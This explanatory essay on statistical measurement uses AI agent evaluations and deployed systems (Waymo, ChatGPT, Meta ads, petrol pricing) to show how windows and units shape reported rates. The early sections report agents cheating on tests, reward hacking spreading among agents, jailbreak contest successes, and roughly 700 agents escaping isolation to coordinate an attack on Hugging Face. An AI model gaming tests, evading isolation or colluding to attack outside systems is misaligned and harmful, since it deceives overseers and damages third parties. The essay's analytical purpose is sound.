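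| Steps per run | Every run has a 1% rate | Half the runs have a 2% rate, half have 0% | One run in 100 violates at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 56 | 43% | 34% | 1% |
| 560 | 99.6% | 50% | 1% |

If runs have n steps and violations occur at an average rate of p per step, the share of runs with at least one violation can range from p, when the violations fill whole runs, to np (at most 100%), when they are spread over as many runs as possible. For 56-step runs with a 1% rate, the share is between 1% and 56%.

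Inferring a per-call rate from a per-run rate is just as unsafe, because violations may not be independent. An agent that has failed to find a solution in one place may well look in another. Agents attempted to cheat in 33% of Cybench runs, which would imply cheating in about 0.7% of tool calls if violations were independent. If each cheating run instead contained 12 cheating calls, the rate per call would be 7%, and a formula that assumes independence would then predict cheating in 98% of runs.

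An exact version does exist for agents that change as they go. Let hₜ be the chance that a run has its first violation at step t, among runs that are clean up to then. The chance of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

This holds whether or not the steps are independent, but hₜ is easy to misread. In the table's middle column, the chance of a first violation starts at 1%. After 100 steps, most of the agents with a 2% rate have already broken the rule and dropped out of the clean group, so the chance of a first violation at the next step is only 0.23%. An evaluator might conclude that agents grow more honest during a run, even though no agent has changed.

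In Gray Swan's tracker, successes cluster among a minority of human learners. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to break their safeguards, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made only 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one success. Yet only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some entrants probably made very few attempts, and the models differed greatly in how easily they broke. People can also reuse a method that works, so their later successes are not new discoveries.

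The length of a record also affects detection. Kouremetis and colleagues used a language model to read the transcripts, and found that it overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages. The average transcript had about 111. They added an automatic search for suspicious patterns and had a person settle the remaining disagreements. Without a second check, an evaluator could find less cheating in long runs simply because there is more to read.

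*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), labels both single actions and whole runs. Every model AISI tested attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity runs. This is worrying, but the share of models that ever cheat depends on how many times evaluators test each one. Even with a perfect monitor, a model that cheats in 1% of runs has a 21% chance of being caught in 23 runs and a 99% chance in 500. AISI's monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its rates for each model as lower bounds.

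### Early and late windows

An agent's behavior can change over a long session because of what it has read, tried or remembered. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests agents on text games with built-in opportunities to cheat. A game ends when the agent wins, loses or runs out of turns. A trajectory is one or more games in a row, with the agent remembering all the earlier ones. The paper measures hacking over whole trajectories because agents often start hacking only after they have accumulated context.

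Suppose an agent plays ten games in a row and cheats only in the last four. Its hacking rate is 40% per game and 100% per trajectory. If an evaluator clears the agent's memory after every game, the agent will play each one as if it were the first, and the evaluator will report a rate of 0%.

A higher rate for trajectories than for single games does not prove that conduct drifts, however. An agent with a constant 5% chance of cheating in each game would cheat at least once in 40% of ten-game trajectories. To detect drift, an experimenter has to compare conduct in the same game at different levels of experience, for example by giving the game to one agent with an empty memory and to another that has already played nine games.

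*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports comparisons of this kind from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did.

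The effect persisted when Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen only an empty record. Both groups had the same new problem and record, so the 38-point difference came from their history. An auditor who read only the logs of the new problem would see agents behaving differently in identical situations and might attribute the difference to chance. An auditor would face the same difficulty with an agent that writes notes or revises its own instructions between tasks, unless the auditor kept every version.

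Catching a cheat did not restore the agents' original behavior either. Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, and most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In a test where an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated afterwards. An evaluator who counts only accepted cheats could therefore report no cheating in the first time window and be surprised by cheating in the second.

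These experiments show that exposure can change agents' behavior within a few rounds, but not how fast it would change in ordinary work, where most submissions an agent reads might be honest. To find out, an evaluator could report the rate by round and by what each agent had seen, instead of one rate for the session.

### One attack or 700

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The 44% alone cannot show who influenced whom, because two neighbours who both cheat each count as having a cheating neighbour. The experiments with labels are better evidence of the cause. But because neighbours tended to behave alike, the 256 agents in a network are not independent tests.

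In July 2026, a much larger case arose outside a planned experiment when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that used a shared message board and roughly 700 that took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the figure of 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were involved.

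The 700 agents are 58% of the 1,200 on the board, but only about 0.8% to 3.5% of all the agents launched, depending on how many tens of thousands there were. The 1,200 are not a fair sample of the rest, since most of the agents that went looking for a way to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

Some of the other 500 agents may never have had the chance to join, because the board opened on 8 July and the attack began on the 11th, by which time some early users may have finished their runs. On the afternoon of the 11th, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part. The share that joined was therefore probably well above 58% among agents that had the opportunity. If the window had closed on 10 July, the measured share would have been zero.

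The agents were also far from independent. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, reports that one internal OpenAI model was the main participant and that a second, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. One agent founded the board, and a successor became a central coordinator. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, nine had received assignments that Wijk and colleagues could trace to this coordinator. With so small a sample, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

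Statisticians have a formula for how much information a cluster of related cases contains. If m cases have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases when someone estimates a rate from them. With no correlation, 700 agents count as 700. A correlation of 0.01 reduces them to 88, a correlation of 0.1 to 10, and a perfect correlation to one. Nobody has measured ρ for this attack, but agents that share a model, a message board and a coordinator could easily have a correlation above 0.1.

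Whether to count one attack or 700 depends on the question. If a rule forbids every agent from entering outside systems, 700 runs contain a breach, and each needs investigating. For Hugging Face, the harm came from what the agents did together. The most natural unit for estimating how often such an attack will happen is the launch of a large group of agents, which makes this one attack.

If 700 breaches were independent, they would give a much more certain estimate of the long-run average than a single attack would. An evaluator who repeated the launch under the same conditions could expect an average of between about 650 and 750 breaches per launch. With a single attack, the usual calculation for rare events gives a long-run average that could range from about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per launch. Similar launches without an attack would lower that estimate, but only if someone had counted them.

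Rates per agent can also make two different dangers look the same. Suppose two companies each launch 1,000 agents 100 times. At the first company, ten agents misbehave in every launch, each acting alone. At the second, no agents misbehave in the first 99 launches, and all 1,000 misbehave together in the last. Both companies have a rate of 1% per agent, but the first might handle its ten cases per launch routinely, while the second has a 1% chance per launch of an incident that may overwhelm its staff.

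The number of attacks counted also depends on the dates covered. The investigation covered activity up to 13 July. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Over a longer period, investigators might count several attacks instead of one, or find that all the activity was part of the same attack. To decide which, they would have to establish which agents began misbehaving on their own and which did so after contact with others. Vaid could establish this by controlling what each agent saw.

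## Observation of deployed systems

Researchers who observe systems in ordinary use have to estimate what would have happened without them, because nobody randomly assigned pricing software to German petrol stations or driverless taxis to American streets. Their choice of time window and unit of aggregation affects that estimate as well as the headline figure.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

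Software that automatically sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what it costs them. German petrol prices are public, but no public record shows which stations use the software or when they started. The economists inferred which stations had adopted it, and when, by looking for structural breaks, abrupt and lasting changes in how a station sets its prices. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available.

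In an earlier version of the paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, the average margin did not change if one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

The comparison with monopolies helps identify the cause. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should also have raised them at stations with no competitor. Clark and Ershov conclude that the software may have softened competition.

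An average over all adopting markets would have hidden this pattern. If 70 two-station markets had one adopter and 30 had two, the average rise would be 8.4%, which is wrong for every market. A regulator who examined one adopter at a time could also have missed that the increase depends on what the competing station uses.

The average can also rise over time while the effect in each kind of market stays the same. If both stations had the software in 20% of adopting markets in the first year and in 60% in the second, the average increase in margins would go from 5.6% to 16.8%. This mix effect could be mistaken for the software learning to charge more. To find out whether the software learns, an analyst would have to follow the same markets from the month in which the second station adopted. The length of that window also matters, because if two programs took a year to learn not to undercut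 each other, a six-month study would show no increase and a two-year average would show half the eventual increase.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, and their margins might have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which influence whether a station adopts but should not depend on conditions at that station. This method fails if headquarters made other changes at the same time, such as a new pricing strategy. The economists also inferred the adoption dates, which adds error. If they missed an adopter, they would have classed a market with two adopters as having one, understating the difference between the two kinds of market.

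### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas and compares their crash record with an estimate of the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its latest figures, covering 271.3 million miles through June 2026, show 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the estimate, and 82% fewer with any injury.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
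|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The choice of benchmark matters because human crash rates vary widely from place to place. Measured against human drivers in Phoenix, Waymo's San Francisco cars would have 66% fewer injury crashes instead of 90% fewer. The overall figure also depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%.

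Waymo also adjusts for location within each city. Human drivers crash more often in dense districts, so Waymo standardises the human rate by weighting each district by the miles its own cars drive there. It cannot do the same for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too easy to beat if Waymo's cars do a smaller share of their driving at night than people do, and too hard to beat if they do a larger share. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles by day and nine at night. If people drive 10% of their miles at night and Waymo drives 30%, the unadjusted benchmark is 3.6 and the matched one is 4.8. At Waymo's actual rate of 0.67, the reduction would rise from 81% to 86%.

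Waymo's figures are running totals, which can conceal recent changes. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction after 220 million. The increase is weak evidence of improvement, since the latest figure rests on about three crashes where 58 were expected. The reduction in crashes with any injury was 82% both times.

Subtracting one running total from the next gives an estimate for the latest quarter alone. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 707 fewer injury crashes than expected through March 2026. The total through June is 841, so April to June accounts for 134, provided that Waymo did not revise its earlier figures. Allowing for rounding in the published percentages, that is a reduction of 80% to 86% for the quarter, in line with the rest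 of the record. The running total alone could not have shown this, because it would still show a 69% reduction if Waymo's cars had crashed as often as human drivers from April to June.

The choice of unit can also distort the comparison. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it compares them with the human rate of crashed vehicles per mile. If injury crashes involve as many vehicles on average as other crashes, using human crashes per mile instead would wrongly lower the 82% reduction to about 68%.

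*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of driverless cars from several companies, compares the mix of crash types. This measure needs no mileage data, but it cannot show whether crashes are more or less frequent. In Waymo's record, front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of injury crashes, against about 17% in the human benchmark. Yet Waymo had 88 of these collisions where human drivers would have had 169. Their share is higher because Waymo's other types of crash were even further below the human benchmark.

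Critics question whether driverless cars should be compared with the average driver, since that average includes drunk drivers and old cars. One alternative is to compare them only with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data from 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than the newest ones. Another is to compare them with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo crashed less often per mile in San Francisco than human ride-hail drivers, while its rival Cruise crashed significantly more often, a difference that a single rate for all driverless cars would have hidden.

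Another criticism is that Waymo has to report even minor crashes, whereas people often don't tell the police about theirs. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. But the comparison of crashes in which an airbag deployed doesn't use this correction, and it also shows a reduction of 82%.

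Quartz (2026) reports the further objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow, so it cannot show how the cars would do elsewhere. There also aren't enough miles yet to judge deaths separately. But on the roads it covers, the comparison would have to overstate the human injury rate more than fivefold for Waymo to be no safer than human drivers, and none of these criticisms suggests an error that large.

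### Distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress, and gives each estimate for two units.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
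| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figures for suicide differ partly because their definitions differ. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. For the other two signs, the figures differ mainly because one is a share of users and the other is a share of messages. One message is enough for a user to be counted for the whole week, even if all their other messages are about something else.

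The two shares are linked by

flagged messages per flagged user = messages per user × (share of messages ÷ share of users).

If users send 50 messages a week on average, OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania work out to about seven flagged messages per flagged user. OpenAI rounds these small percentages, so the true number could be from three to 12. The flagged messages are also clustered. If they were scattered at random among people who each send 50 messages a week, about 0.5% of users would have at least one that week, seven times the reported share.

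The share of users is the right measure for estimating how many people may need help. The news site The Decoder used it to estimate that, of roughly 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal intent. The share of messages is better for estimating how much traffic a specialised safety system would have to handle. Quoted alone, it could make the problem seem negligible, because routine work adds millions of ordinary ChatGPT messages to the total without making anyone safer.

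A week is also an arbitrary window. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal intent each week, the total over four weeks could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to 4.8 million, if they are all different. The weekly share doesn't show whether a small group is in lasting trouble or a larger one is passing through a crisis, and the two groups might need different kinds of help.

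The share of users is more sensitive to false alarms than the share of messages. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, scattered at random among people who each send 50 a week, the errors would add 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages, a tenth of the figure for psychosis and mania. But they would flag about 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07%.

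OpenAI has described risks that become clear only over time, from signals spread over several messages. It has also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken during long conversations. In its example, the model first suggests a suicide hotline but might give a harmful answer many messages later. An average over all messages would give little weight to such failures if most conversations are short.

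OpenAI also reports on how well ChatGPT responds, which neither share measures. It says an update cut unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in ordinary use. On a test of more than 1,000 conversations chosen to be hard, automated grading rated 92% of responses satisfactory, up from 27%, which is an 89% cut in failures. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. The three results come from different conversations and graders, and the last also uses a different baseline. OpenAI gives no starting rate for the 65% cut, so it could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

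These observations do not show whether ChatGPT eases or worsens anyone's distress, since people already in distress may turn to it. OpenAI also warns that it may change its definitions and methods, so a later rise or fall in the figures might not reflect a change in users or in the model.

### Who sees housing ads on Meta

In 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Justice Department alleged that its advertising system discriminated in choosing who saw housing ads. *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department's case summary, describes the Variance Reduction System (VRS) that Meta built as a result. While an ad is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with those eligible to see it, and adjusts Meta's bids to reach groups that are underrepresented among those who have seen it.

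Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consultancy that reviews Meta's compliance, sets out the measure. An impression is one display of an ad to one user. For each ad,

variance = ½ Σ |group's share of potential impressions − group's share of actual impressions|.

The potential impressions are all the ads of any kind that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. If men and women each account for half of these, but men get 40% of a housing ad's impressions and women 60%, the variance is 10%. Meta has to keep the variance within 10% for a set share of ads in each four-month period, and within 5% for a smaller share. Sex and race have separate targets, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas. The targets apply to ads with at least 300 impressions, counting repeat displays to the same person, and are slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000.

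For ads with at least 300 impressions, these shares had a variance of 10% or less:

| Period | By sex (target 90.2%) | By race (target 80.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2023 | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| January–April 2024 | 94.2% | 81.4% |
| May–August 2024 | 93.7% | 83.8% |

Meta passed each time, although in the last period about one ad in six still had a variance above 10% by race.

The rule about which ads belong to a period changed at the start of 2024. Before then, an ad counted only if it started and finished within the same four months. If ads start evenly through the year, that rule includes about 75% of those that run for 30 days, 26% of those that run for 90, and none that run for more than four months. Since 2024 Meta has had to count every ad that finishes in the period, whenever it started. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the old rule had not made Meta's results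 look much better. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Guidehouse found that Meta had left some ads out of the first period under the new rule. These ads also belonged to another category, such as employment, and including them did not change the verdict.

A total for each ad also doesn't show when people saw it. If an ad for a flat goes mostly to men in its first week and mostly to women in its second, the variance may be zero, but the flat may be taken before most of the women see the ad.

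Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, object to both units in the measure, impressions and ads. Counting impressions ignores how many people see an ad. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. Counting ads gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet a target of 81% of ads while leaving out most impressions.

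That calculation shows only what the targets permit. Meta's actual results for larger ads are somewhat reassuring. From May to August 2024, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within 10% by race, a slightly higher share than among all ads with at least 300 impressions. But this group still combines ads with 1,001 impressions and ads with millions.

Imana and colleagues also ran an independent test with 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the VRS on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the average number of people reached fell by 9.8%, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the ad when the system was on. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025)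 also warns that Meta can meet its targets by showing ads to fewer people in the better-served group.

This test is closer to an experiment than the other evidence on deployed systems, but the two ads in a pair went to different random audiences, where competition from other advertisers may have differed. The researchers also had no access to Meta's figures for potential impressions, so they used the average audience of the ads that ran with the VRS. A system that steered every ad towards the same wrong mix would have looked almost perfect by that standard. Each ad had a $20 budget and ran for a day, so the results cannot show how Meta treats large campaigns.

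### Who chose the window, and who can change it

| Case | Who chose the window and unit | What an outsider can recompute |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | Independent economists | Margins over other periods and groups of stations, after inferring who adopted the software |
| Waymo | Waymo | Crash rates by quarter, city or crash type, but not by hour |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Only conversions of the published shares, such as numbers of people |
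| Housing ads | Meta and the Justice Department, with a court's approval | For the reviewer, results weighted by impressions, but not by people reached |

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, which outsiders can match with federally required reports. They can also check whether the running total hides a bad quarter. OpenAI keeps its users' conversations private for good reason, so nobody outside the company can find out what share of users would be flagged over a month, or how many of the flags are wrong.

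Meta's case shows that an official check may not be independent. Guidehouse calculated exactly the same results as Meta in every period, but from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad. The match rules out arithmetic errors in the final steps. Guidehouse also tested Meta's methods on artificial data, but according to Imana and colleagues it had little ability to verify the real counts. These researchers could not see the counts either, but by buying their own ads they could measure how many people each one reached, which the official measure leaves out.
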